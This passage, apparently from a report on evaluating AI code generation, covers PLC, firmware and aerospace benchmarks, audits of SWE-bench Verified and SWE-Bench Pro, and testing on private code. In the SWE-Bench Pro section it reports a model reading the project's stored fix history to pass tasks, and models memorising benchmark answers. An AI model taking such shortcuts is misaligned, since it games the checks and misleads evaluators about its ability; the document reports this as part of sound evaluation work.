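Public Structured Text code is so scarce that researchers often reuse the same source. *AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assembled a benchmark of 914 PLC tasks, 718 of them from OSCAT, a volunteer-maintained open-source library. An earlier project tested its method on 40 samples from OSCAT. Another released only 23 tasks, and a third had GPT-4 translate Python exercises into Structured Text, though the translations may not resemble anything a control engineer writes.

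OSCAT consists largely of general functions, such as date and text handling, along with network tools and building automation. Half of the OSCAT tasks have reference solutions of 20 lines or fewer. A professional might well use these functions in a plant, but a general library is unlikely to include a particular plant's interlocks and start-up sequences. The main problem with relying on it is therefore missing coverage, whatever the quality of its code.

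Professional PLC code can be public too. Yang and colleagues took 151 of the other tasks from a function library that Siemens publishes for its own controllers, and 45 from a Siemens programming competition.

Vendor dialects add a difficulty unrelated to the programmer's skill. Yang and colleagues compare two versions of a first-in, first-out queue. On a Beckhoff controller, the programmer can write the queue as an object with its own methods and use pointers to handle any type of data. The Siemens version is procedural and needs a proprietary data type and a special instruction for copying it. Textbook Structured Text programs declare their variables in a block at the top, but Kersting and colleagues explain that Mitsubishi Electric's converter rejects such blocks and that engineers must define the variables in a separate editor. A model that learns from an expert's Siemens program can therefore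 learn habits that are wrong on a Mitsubishi controller.

### Professional code in public

Some of the best embedded software is public. Zephyr is an operating system for small devices, hosted by the Linux Foundation, and chip makers pay engineers to work on it. Its coding guidelines draw on MISRA C, and it includes functions to clean and invalidate a data cache, the steps missing from the faulty sensor driver. PX4 is an autopilot that companies build into commercial drones. NASA has released two flight software frameworks, the core Flight System (cFS) and F Prime. The core of cFS ran on the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, and F Prime ran on the Mars helicopter Ingenuity. Boll and colleagues also found a NASA project with more than six years of active development among the public Simulink models they studied.

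These examples show that public code can be professional work. Most of this code is infrastructure, such as operating systems, drivers, communication software and frameworks, which many organisations need but few compete on. A chip maker, for example, has a reason to publish a good driver because it helps sell the chip.

The suspicion is better founded for the software that runs on top. The dosing logic of an infusion pump is part of what its maker sells, and a water plant keeps its interlocks private for security. A space mission that uses cFS adds its own applications, and NASA can release the framework without releasing those. Public substitutes for such code tend to be teaching examples, hobby projects and research prototypes, which did not have to satisfy a regulator. Even if its source files are excellent, a public repository may also lack a hazard analysis, a record of rejected designs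 and links from each requirement to its tests.

A benchmark with reference solutions from Zephyr would be much less likely to reward amateur code than one built from hobby projects, but it would still have no tasks on pump dosing.

### When models have manuals but little code

These comparisons don't measure what an AI model can do. A large difference between public and private code may not matter, because a model that handles 70 blocks might handle 1,000 just as well. Even a difference of a few lines may matter a great deal, as it does between the correct sensor driver and the faulty one, and no statistic about size, complexity or number of authors would distinguish those two. To find out whether a shortage of public code hurts performance, researchers have to run models on similar tasks in well-documented and poorly documented settings.

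Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CodegenBench*, did this with supercomputer processors. They compared x86, the family found in most servers, with two Chinese designs. Kunpeng uses the widespread ARM instruction set, so a fair amount of relevant code is public. Sunway is far more unusual. Each chip has four groups of cores, in which one core directs 64 others, and the programmer has to move data between them explicitly. The researchers gave nine models 106 standard linear algebra routines (BLAS) on x86 and Kunpeng, and 20 other computing tasks, called kernels, on Kunpeng and Sunway. They scored each model by pass@1. The results for four of the models, all from the first half of 2026 or earlier, were:

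| Model | BLAS on x86 | BLAS on Kunpeng | Kernels on Kunpeng | Kernels on Sunway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 76% | 64% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 49% | 6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 22% | 14% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 21% | 21% | 0% |

In Li and colleagues' tests, the weaker models scored much lower on Kunpeng than on x86, but Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, scored slightly higher, and its predecessor scored the same on both. These results don't support their description of a substantial drop across all models. They may mean that a strong model needs fewer public examples before it can work on an unfamiliar processor.

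The drop from Kunpeng to Sunway is larger and affects most of the models that could solve any of the kernels, although Qwen 3.6 Plus did better on Sunway. Opus 4.7 made five attempts at each of the 20 Sunway kernels. It succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts on ten of them and in none of the 50 attempts on the other ten. Random errors would have spread the failures more evenly, so the split suggests that the model lacked something specific that the ten unsolved kernels required.

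Li and colleagues blame the scarcity of public material, but they are inconsistent about which kind. Their abstract refers to limited public documentation, while their discussion of the results says that both Chinese designs have extensive documentation but too little example code. The difference matters for closed domains, where manuals are often easier to get than working programs. A simpler explanation is that Sunway is harder to program. A skilled human with the same manuals might also do worse on it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty complicate comparisons between processors. The sample of twenty kernels is also small.

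An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the processor and the kernels fixed and changing only what the model can read. One group of runs would get no extra material, another the manuals, and a third the manuals plus working Sunway programs for other tasks. If the third group did much better than the second, a shortage of example code would be a likely cause. If all three did equally badly, the processor's difficulty would be a better explanation. The Mitsubishi project came close to such a test when it gave GPT-5 vendor material and a longer prompt. Many more of the model's programs then compiled, so much of the handicap, at least in getting code to compile, disappeared without any new public code.

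## What audits of public benchmarks have found

Yang and colleagues assembled 914 PLC tasks, for which the main oracle is compilation. A program passes if the vendor's software accepts it, whatever it would do to a machine. Auditors can test how reliable such verdicts are by going through a benchmark's tasks and checking whether the oracle is right. PLC engineers have audited one public benchmark, and OpenAI has audited two benchmarks of general programming. In each audit, they found faults in more than a quarter of the tasks they checked.

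### Tests of PLC code and Simulink models

Yang and colleagues built a code-writing system around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The system's programs compiled on more than 90% of the tasks from each of three sources, compared with 15% to 58% for the model alone. Those scores are now out of date, but the results from running some of the programs are still relevant. The researchers took 71 tasks on which both their system and a rival system had produced code that compiled, and ran test cases they had first checked against the reference solutions. Their system's code passed every test on 35 of the 71 tasks, so about half of these programs contained errors, unless some of the tests were too strict.

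The high compilation rate is also partly due to the benchmark itself. The system looks up similar solved tasks to use as examples, and for the Siemens tasks it drew these from the benchmark's own reference solutions. A filter excluded an example only if its name contained the current task's name, or vice versa. Without the lookup, the rate on the Siemens library fell from 93% to 60%. Yang and colleagues argue that engineers also have similar code to hand in real projects. That is a good reason to include the lookup, but the 93% rate is a poor guide to performance on tasks without similar solved examples.

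Three automation engineers and two doctoral students rated 41 of the programs that compiled. Their average safety rating was 4.53 out of 5, but they also found faults that no compiler reports. In one program, an interlock between forward and reverse rotation relied on the state of a button. A reviewer pointed out that the relay responds with a delay, so the button's state doesn't show what the equipment is doing.

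*SimuVerity* (2026), a newer benchmark, scores whether a Simulink model runs separately from whether it is fit for use. Six AI systems produced a Simulink model that would run in 69% of attempts, but only 48% of attempts passed the benchmark's check for a qualified engineering implementation. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, 42.86, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 41.72. *SimuVerity* describes even the best score as far from fully meeting the engineering requirements.

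*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses a much stronger check on PLC code than compiling it. People wrote formal properties for each task, which are precise statements of what the program must do. A model checker then tries to prove or refute that each property holds in every state the program can reach. One task asks for an LED that lights when one button is on and another is off. A property for this task requires the LED to be on whenever the buttons are in those positions at the end of a scan cycle. A program that never turns the LED off would also satisfy this property, so the choice of properties matters as much as their wording.

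The benchmark's first release had 23 tasks, and a system based on GPT-4o solved 8 of the 16 easy ones and 2 of the 7 medium ones. The benchmark has since grown to 117 tasks. GPT-5.5 passes 72% of the tasks in a repaired version without added tools or guidance, and 82% inside an agent built for PLC work. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report both figures in their paper on *SemaPLC*, a project of the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA. The paper also reports the engineers' audit.

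### Tests for firmware and aviation

The firmware benchmark EmbedBench has 126 cases. For each case, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *EmbedAgent*, randomly chose one to three types of component from a list of seven, including LEDs, buttons and small motors, and up to three of each. Volunteers then invented a problem that used all the parts. The volunteers were not senior engineers; they had computer science degrees and one to three years of experience in embedded programming. The models' code runs on a virtual Arduino in Wokwi, an online circuit simulator. In some tasks, the model has to move a working program to an ESP32 or a Raspberry Pi Pico.

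The best score for writing Arduino code from a given circuit was 55.6%, by DeepSeek-R1, but that model dates from early 2025, so the score is weak evidence about current models. A script checks the state of the simulated parts, so a program can't pass by printing that the LED is on. This catches some practical mistakes, such as poor handling of "bounce", where a mechanical button can register several presses from one push. Bounce caused 43 of the 108 errors on button tasks. But every state the script checks has to last at least two seconds, to allow for network delays, so the benchmark can't test whether firmware reacts within a millisecond, which a brake controller may have to do.

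Working practitioners wrote the aviation benchmark *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026). Brooker, Hughes and a small group of colleagues with experience in air traffic management, ground operations and commercial flying wrote its 300 multiple-choice questions, mostly about airport ground operations and regulations. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 led with 82.7%, followed by GPT-5 with 80.3%. Aviation professionals scored about 95%, but this figure comes from an informal quiz of a few people at a conference. *Pre-Flight* measures knowledge of published rules, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can write flight software.

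*Using Large Language Models for Aerospace Code Generation* (2025) presents RepoSpace, a benchmark of 825 functions from real spaceborne projects, a rare case of professional code from a mostly closed field. A language model drafted the task descriptions, and three master's students with aerospace backgrounds checked them. Nobody ran the models' answers, because the projects' own tests were tied to particular missions. The main score is CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to a reference solution and is also used in RealEmbedBench. DeepSeek-V3, another model that newer ones have overtaken, scored highest, at 33.48%, but this doesn't show what share of its functions would have worked.

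*Evaluating Large Language Models for Requirements Question Answering* also draws partly on companies' software, along with books and research, for its 6,696 question-and-answer pairs about aerospace software requirements. None of the three aviation and space benchmarks tests whether a model can produce aircraft software together with the evidence that DO-178C requires.

### What PLC engineers found in 117 tasks

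Tu and colleagues wanted to use the 117 Agents4PLC tasks to compare their own agent with others, so they had PLC engineers check the tasks first. In three rounds, the engineers found defects in the oracle for 43 tasks, or 37%. A further review brought the number of revised tasks to 53. The repaired benchmark has 607 properties, about five per task.

Tu and colleagues name six types of defect:

- erroneous constants
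- contradictions
- tautologies, which are properties that hold whatever the program does
- thresholds that nothing in the requirement supports
- duplicate properties
- requirements too vague to determine what the program should do

They don't say how common each type of defect was or give scores from before the repairs, so the effect on any model's result is unknown. It could be small, because a defect doesn't always change the verdict.

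The reason is that a program passes a task if the verifier confirms at least 80% of the task's properties. If one of five properties contains the wrong constant, a correct program still satisfies the other four, which is exactly 80%, and passes. If the task has only four properties, the same defect leaves a correct program with 75%, and it fails. A tautology can instead let an incorrect program pass. A program that violates one of four sound properties scores 75% and fails, but adding a tautology raises its score to four out of five, and it passes.

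The 80% pass threshold also creates a problem that correcting individual properties can't solve. A program can violate one property in five and still pass, even if that property describes an interlock. An engineer who saw a pump start when the interlock should have blocked it would reject the program, even if the rest of its behaviour was right. Tu and colleagues kept the threshold that Liu and colleagues had used in 2024, which makes the results easier to compare but leaves the test too lenient.

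Liu and colleagues' first release already showed signs of empty properties. They classed 10 of its 101 properties as trivial because these checked assertions (statements in the code that must hold at a given point), but the reference code contained none.

### Programs with timers

Even a correct property is no use if the verifier can't determine whether a program satisfies it. Tu and colleagues looked at how often this happens in a separate pool of 1,293 programs written by their agent. For each property, the verifier returns satisfied, violated or inconclusive. An inconclusive result may mean that the verifier ran out of time, failed to translate the program or doesn't support a construct in it.

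| Programs | Number of programs | Properties | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers or decimal numbers | 916 | 4,653 | 24% |
| Decimal numbers | 345 | 1,845 | 13% |
| Timers | 32 | 174 | 100% |

All 174 properties of the programs with timers came back inconclusive. The benchmark counts an inconclusive property as unsatisfied, so these programs fail however well they work. In the earlier formula, the oracle's sensitivity for such programs is zero.

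Timers are common in control work. An engineer who wants a pump motor to rest between starts would normally use the standard on-delay timer, the block involved in all 32 of these programs. A model could get a verdict from the verifier by writing a program that counts scan cycles instead, but the rest period would then change if someone changed the cycle time. The oracle could therefore favour a program that many engineers would reject.

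The pool is separate from the benchmark, so it doesn't show how many of the 117 tasks call for a timer. Timers may be uncommon in the benchmark too, since only 32 programs in the pool use them. But the verifier also gave no answer on almost a quarter of the properties of the simplest programs, so some of the tasks that GPT-5.5 "failed" were probably never judged. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the pass rate measures success under the verification tools they used. Running the programs would settle some of these cases, but only for the inputs tested.

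### OpenAI's audits of general coding tests

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair faults in public Python projects. The model is given a description of the fault and the code from before the original repair, and its answer must pass hidden tests that came with that repair. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 that looked sound. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

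OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a second look at the set. OpenAI gave its o3 model 64 attempts at each task and picked out 138 that it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the solution that the description didn't require. One test imported a function by the name `get_annotation`, which appears nowhere in the task, so any repair that used another name failed.
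- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One original repair fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have bad tests, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit found bad tests in 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 if all the others are sound. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

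A model can pass a faulty test if it has memorized the details the test checks for. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for memorized benchmark content, adapting the prompts over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the task in some cases. Strict tests lowered scores while contamination raised them, and the two effects need not cancel out for any particular model.

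OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them public and others drawn from private code. The best pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

This time OpenAI ran an automated filter on the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the whole public set, which flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. AI agents with access to the code and the ability to run tests examined each task several times, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. It counts the 445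 unflagged tasks as sound, so the true share would be higher if the filter missed many broken ones.

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little, which let an incomplete repair pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. A reviewer might miss a test that accepts bad code because, unlike one that rejects good code, it leaves no puzzling failure to investigate.

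A model can still pass a broken task. If none could, the highest possible score would be between 66% and 73%, depending on which review is right. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed a good number of broken tasks. Some of those passes would be incomplete repairs that the tests were too weak to catch. In other cases, the model may have guessed what an unclear task wanted, or had seen the answer. OpenAI had earlier found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though less than in Verified.

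### Which way the defects push the scores

| Defect | Benchmark | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the solution | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro | Too low |
| Tests check something the task doesn't state, or the task is vague | All three | Too low |
| Wrong constants, contradictions | Agents4PLC | Too low |
| Misleading task description | SWE-Bench Pro | Too low |
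| Verifier reaches no verdict | Agents4PLC | Too low |
| Tautologies | Agents4PLC | Too high |
| Tests check too little | SWE-Bench Pro | Too high |
| Duplicate properties | Agents4PLC | Either |

Most of the entries are marked "too low", but they don't establish that public benchmarks generally underrate models, because of how OpenAI picked its samples. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, which nobody reviewed. The PLC engineers didn't choose their tasks by whether a model had failed them, and they did find tautologies.

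For a company that makes infusion pumps, passing bad code is a more dangerous mistake than failing good code. An audit for such a company should therefore include a random sample of the answers that passed, and the auditors should read the code as well as the tests.

The shares of defective tasks in the three audits also can't be used to rank the benchmarks, because the audits didn't all use the same standard. The engineers counted any defect in a PLC task's oracle, including ones that might never change a verdict, while OpenAI counted only problems serious enough to make a task extremely hard or its result misleading.

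### Sound tests on the wrong tasks

Auditors take each task as given and check whether the oracle fits it. They can prove an oracle wrong, sometimes with a single example, but this can't show that the tasks are the ones that matter in the trade. Even if auditors confirmed every test in EmbedBench, its tasks would still be problems that volunteers invented around randomly chosen parts, with no DMA or data cache.

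The Agents4PLC tasks are similarly limited because each requires only a single standalone program unit, while much of a control engineer's work is fitting new logic into an existing project. Repairing the properties didn't change that. Tu and colleagues built 65 more tasks from the control narratives in *Spec2Control*, and in these tasks the model's code has to run inside a larger project.

Repairs can take a benchmark further from professional practice. Suppose a property requires a pump to rest for 60 seconds between starts, but the task description doesn't mention a rest. An auditor could rightly delete this as an unsupported threshold, but it may have been the only place where the benchmark reflected something an engineer would want. Adding the rest to the description would be a better repair.

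### Who can audit a closed domain

OpenAI's audits took a lot of skilled work. Reviewing 138 tasks six times each required more than 800 reviews, and reviewing 286 tasks five times each required more than 1,400. Many people can review Python tasks, and they can look up a project's conventions in its public code. Yang and colleagues only wanted ratings of 90 PLC programs, but the five experts they found ran out of time after 65 ratings.

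AI models can do part of an audit. Brooker and Hughes reviewed the questions that models most often got wrong in Pre-Flight and found some on which nearly all the models chose the same answer, but the answer key gave a different one. Two of the keys were wrong, one about the definition of "operational control" and the other about a dispatcher's duty to brief the pilot. After the keys were corrected, all but one of the models got those questions right.

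This worked because the regulations are public, so the models had a good chance of knowing them and a person could check who was right. On a question about where ground crews must put safety cones, the models also agreed on an answer that contradicted the key, but the key matched the manual. The models had given the common practice instead of the rule. In a closed domain, models that learned from the same public code may have the same gap in their knowledge, and their agreement would then mislead an auditor. An agent with access to a production board could run the code on it and get better evidence.

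That leaves practicing engineers, most of whose employers have an interest in the result. Reading public tasks reveals nothing about an employer's code, but explaining why a threshold is wrong might reveal something if the right value comes from the company's own plant. The data for RepoSpace are available only on request, so an outside auditor would first need the researchers' cooperation.

Tu and colleagues, who audited Agents4PLC, had their own agent to test. They repaired the benchmark and then reported that their agent beat the three rival systems on it with every model they tried. But they scored all the systems on the same repaired tasks and kept the properties hidden from the agents. They also published the repaired tasks, so a PLC engineer from another company can check whether the 53 revisions were right.

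## Tests run on private code and on synthetic substitutes

The tasks in a public benchmark still come from public material, even after auditors repair them. Testing a model on proprietary work requires private material or a good imitation of it. Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, acquired the code of 18 startups for its tests. ABB could not release its customers' documents, so its researchers created ten fictional industrial plants.

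### Ways to test on closed material

An evaluator can buy or license a codebase, write tasks from it and run each new model on the same tasks. The owner then has to trust the evaluator, and usually the model's developer too, because each request to a model on the developer's servers includes code. Owners with the least to lose are the most likely to agree. For example, a failed startup may sell all its code, but a company that sells an infusion pump has little reason to sell the pump's dosing logic.

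The model can instead run inside the owner's systems. If it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the code never has to leave those systems. A closed model usually runs in the cloud, which some operators of critical infrastructure prohibit. The main advantage of testing in-house is that the owner's engineers can read the output and say whether they would accept it, which is a better check than most public benchmarks have.

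Confidential computing is meant for cases where the owner and the developer don't trust each other. The processor keeps code and data encrypted in memory, so whoever operates the machine can't read them. It also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. A pump maker could load its tasks and a developer could load its model, and each would see only the results they had agreed to share. However, researchers with physical access to such machines have broken some of these protections. A detailed error log could also still reveal an interlock.

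A synthetic substitute is non-confidential test material written to resemble confidential material. Its writers can include only what they know about and think of, so it may well leave out the unwritten practice that made the original worth testing on. Once published, it can also end up in training data.

| Method | Who sees the private material | Who can repeat the test | What outsiders can check |
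|---|---|---|---|
| Buy or license code | The evaluator, and usually the model's developer | The evaluator | The method and the scores |
| Run the model inside the owner's systems | The owner, and the cloud provider if the model is closed | The owner | Whatever the owner reports |
| Confidential computing | Nobody new, if the hardware is secure | Anyone the owner admits | Which program ran, but not whether its tasks are sound |
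| Write synthetic substitutes | The people who write them | Anyone | Everything except the resemblance to the original |

### SWE-Bench Pro's commercial tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) uses both private and public code, so it allows a direct comparison of models' performance on the two. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects. Another 858 tasks come from 12 other open-source projects, and Scale holds these back to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public set. The remaining 276 are commercial tasks from 18 startup codebases. Scale publishes models' scores on these but not the tasks. The startups include companies that Scale acquired, companies that its employees founded and others whose code it bought.

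As in SWE-bench, the model receives the code from before a change, such as a bug fix or new feature, and has to pass the tests that came with that change. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files.

Deng and colleagues reported the first scores in 2025. The newer models' public scores below come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page. Their commercial scores come from Scale's separate commercial leaderboard, which Morph, a company that sells coding tools, recorded in September 2026.

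| Model | Year of test | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
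| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Scale's site also gives GPT-5's public score as 23.1%, a difference too small to matter. All eight models did worse on the commercial tasks, but 276 tasks is a fairly small sample, and the newer commercial scores have a margin of error of about six points. The gaps for the two Claude Opus models and Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance, but the other five are too large for that if the tasks are independent.

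Comparing runs with different limits can make the gap look much larger. For example, Morph's table sets GPT-5's commercial score of 14.9% beside a public score of 41.8%, a gap of 27 points, but the public score comes from a run with different limits. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* code repository, the runs for the 2025 paper stopped at $2 or 50 turns per task, a turn being one round of commands from the model. Scale then repeated the public tasks with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. Scale AI reports that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% under the new limits, up from 17.6%. This gain of 25 points on the same tasks is larger than any gap in the table.

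Scale released a second version of the benchmark in September 2026. According to Morph, it has 642 checked tasks from the 11 public projects, and models work on them without internet access. On Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 5 leads with 99.4% and scores 98.0% on a subset of especially hard tasks. Both sets contain only public code. Opus 5 has no score on the commercial tasks. The top score there, 51.5%, comes from an older model, so it is weak evidence of what the best models can now do with private code.

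### Why scores fall on private code

People usually suspect that contamination is the cause, because private code is unlikely to be in a model's training data. Deng and colleagues chose public projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source, hoping that AI developers would avoid training on them. But a licence alone doesn't keep code out of a training set, and OpenAI found some contamination in the public tasks.

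A model can also look up the answer during the test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that a model with command-line access could find the fix in the project's stored history or download the repaired code. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub in its runs. Morph cites a bug report in which Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the history on 21 of 100 tasks. The bug report concerned mini-swe-agent, the software Scale used to run the four newer models in the table. Scale has not said whether it used the corrected version.

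But the gaps don't fit this explanation well. An audit by the company Datacurve flagged Opus 4.6 for reading the history but did not flag GPT-5.4. If this behaviour had inflated the public scores, Opus 4.6 should have lost the most on private code, but it lost the least, and GPT-5.4 lost the most. One possible reason is that the commercial tasks also come with their history, which would let a model cheat on both sets.

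Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of commercial codebases. They may be right, but the choice of codebases could produce such a gap even if private code were no harder in general. On the public set, success rates varied from below 10% on some projects to above 50% on others. If the rates for individual codebases had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 11 codebases would typically differ from the average over 18 others by about 5 points, and by more than 11 points about one time in twenty. All eight models did worse on the commercial set, but this is only weak evidence that private code is harder in general, because they all faced the same 18 codebases.

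Faulty tests could also explain part of the gap. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, but nobody outside Scale can audit the commercial ones the same way. Suppose experts would accept 60% of a model's solutions on either set, and both sets of tests wrongly pass 5% of the bad solutions. If the public tests pass 90% of the good solutions and the commercial tests pass only 75%, the model scores 56% on public tasks and 47% on commercial ones, a gap of 9 points even though its work is equally good on both.

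Scale could separate some of these causes with material it already has. It has never released the held-out tasks, which come from public projects. If models did much worse on these than on the public tasks, it would probably be because developers had trained or tuned their models on the published set. If models did equally well on both and worse only on the commercial tasks, that would rule out this explanation. Scale could then compare a model's results on public fixes from before and after its training cutoff, to see whether exposure to the code itself makes a difference. To check the tests, Scale could let a few outside engineers read a random sample of commercial tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the share they find defective.

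Such a check would also answer a question about Scale's independence from Meta, which took a 49% stake in the company in 2025. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads both the original public list and the commercial one. There is no evidence that Meta's developers had access to the commercial tasks, but outsiders have to trust Scale on this.

Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 sort failed attempts into categories, such as wrong solutions and syntax errors, but only for the public set, to avoid leaking the commercial tasks. As a result, nobody has published the reasons for failure on the commercial set, the test that comes closest to private work.

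### Startup code and expert norms

A startup's unreleased code is good material for testing whether a model can work in a codebase it has never seen, but being private doesn't make it expert code. An early-stage startup typically writes quickly, with few people, for a product that may change next month. Its programmers don't have to show a safety assessor which requirement each line meets. The reference solution is the change the startup made, and the tests are the ones its programmers wrote, except those that reviewers considered irrelevant or too broad.

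SWE-Bench Pro's subject matter is also far from firmware. Its tasks are mostly in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go, for consumer apps, business services and developer tools. Private web applications are no more relevant than public ones to firmware problems such as handling a data cache. In the coverage example, where public tasks made up 30% of a field's work, a score on startup code would narrow the interval for an infusion pump maker only if we also assumed that the startups' private work resembles the pump maker's.

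Scale also removed part of what makes a private codebase difficult. People wrote detailed requirements for each task and, where necessary, listed the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. These details prevent many of the unfair failures that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, but they also give the model information that a new employee would have to work out from the code or get from a colleague. Deng and colleagues accept that the descriptions may be too prescriptive.

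The ten tasks in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) depend more on a company's own practices, because the model has to discover each company's rules and conventions and make changes that fit them. The tasks come from production codebases licensed from companies and involve work such as billing, tax calculation and moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had the highest score, 38.8%. The same model in the same tool scored 99.1% on the second version of SWE-Bench Pro.

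That 60-point difference may have little to do with secrecy, because the tasks differ in kind too. The 38.8% is also imprecise because it comes from only ten tasks. Specific Labs ran 640 attempts, eight per task for each of eight combinations of model and tool, but repeated attempts show only how reliably a model solves those tasks, not how it would do on others. Still, the result is a reason not to treat 99% on public tasks as near-complete mastery of company work.

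### ABB's ten invented plants

Koziolek and colleagues studied dozens of control narratives from ABB's customers, for facilities such as offshore wind farms, wastewater treatment plants and power plants. Some were more than 500 pages long. The researchers couldn't publish the narratives because the documents contain the customers' intellectual property. ABB's libraries of function blocks were also confidential, so a test that others could repeat needed substitutes for both the narratives and the libraries.

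The researchers built a generator around a language model to write the narratives. It produced seven from process descriptions in textbooks and three from plant diagrams. The ten plants include a refinery, a steel works, a paper mill and a desalination intake. Experienced control engineers checked that the narratives were about as detailed as commercial ones. The narratives contain 65 sections, which serve as test cases. Each section covers one part of a plant, such as a distillation column, and its interlocks and alarms.

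The substitute library has 13 blocks for jobs such as reading a sensor, driving a motor and keeping two flows in a fixed ratio. ABB's own libraries often have 15 to 20 major blocks, some with more than 50 inputs and outputs. Koziolek and colleagues estimate that the simple versions cover 80% to 90% of what engineers usually need.

Their system, Spec2Control, takes a narrative one section at a time. GPT-5 first picks out the blocks the section needs and the control strategy it implies. Then, in separate steps, GPT-5 places the blocks, connects them, sets their parameters and adds interlocks and alarms. Ordinary software turns the result into a diagram that a control engineer can open and edit.

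The reference answers were 65 diagrams, which subject matter experts reviewed for correctness and completeness. The experts noted that the small library couldn't express every detail, such as some of the operators' controls, and handled interlocks more simply than some commercial libraries do, but they didn't consider these gaps critical.

GPT-5 identified the right control strategy in all 65 sections, set 168 of 173 alarm parameters correctly and made 98.6% of the required control-strategy connections. The last figure covers only the connections that define the strategy, which average about three per section. The diagram for the fertiliser plant's reactor has 32 connections, and most of the others belong to what the researchers call "glue logic", including the timers and the Boolean expressions behind interlocks. The test excluded this logic because engineers can write it in many valid ways,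 so comparing it with a reference would have been unfair. The 98.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5 makes the connections that stop a pump or keep acid out of a full reactor.

Koziolek and colleagues also offer some qualitative evidence. They report that GPT-5 turned interlocks described in separate sentences into correct Boolean expressions and, as a control engineer would, added necessary blocks that were missing from the narrative. They also found that the limited library made some safety features hard to build, and that the model sometimes invented its own logic for these features or left them out. They did not run the diagrams against a simulated plant, but Tu and colleagues later used the same 65 sections to build tasks in which the code has to run.

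The narratives were probably easier to work from than real ones. People had reviewed them before the test, so they contained few of the contradictions, omissions and distorted images found in customers' documents. The synthetic plants are a reasonable test of whether a model can turn a clear specification into standard control logic, but they don't test well whether it can tell that a specification is wrong.

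### When ABB used real projects

Koziolek and colleagues also tried Spec2Control on several commercial projects, including a desalination plant, the water supply of an offshore converter station and an asphalt works, using real narratives and ABB's own libraries. For self-contained sections with a single strategy and no step-by-step sequences, they judged the output to be as good as on the synthetic plants. They gave no scores to support this impression, and they work for the company that is turning the system into a product.

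The researchers were ABB employees with access to the company's documents, but they still had to interview experienced control engineers to set up these tests. Each library also needed its own set of prompts. The libraries' specifications described each block, but only ABB's engineers could explain how to use the libraries and combine the blocks well. Some of the knowledge that makes the domain closed is therefore tacit, or at least unwritten. Someone who tested a model on ABB's private files without the interviews might have found it much less capable.

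The best reason to treat the synthetic scores with caution is that the researchers designed the 13 blocks themselves, so they already knew how the blocks were supposed to fit together. For a commercial library, someone else had to supply that knowledge.

### The time saving with review included

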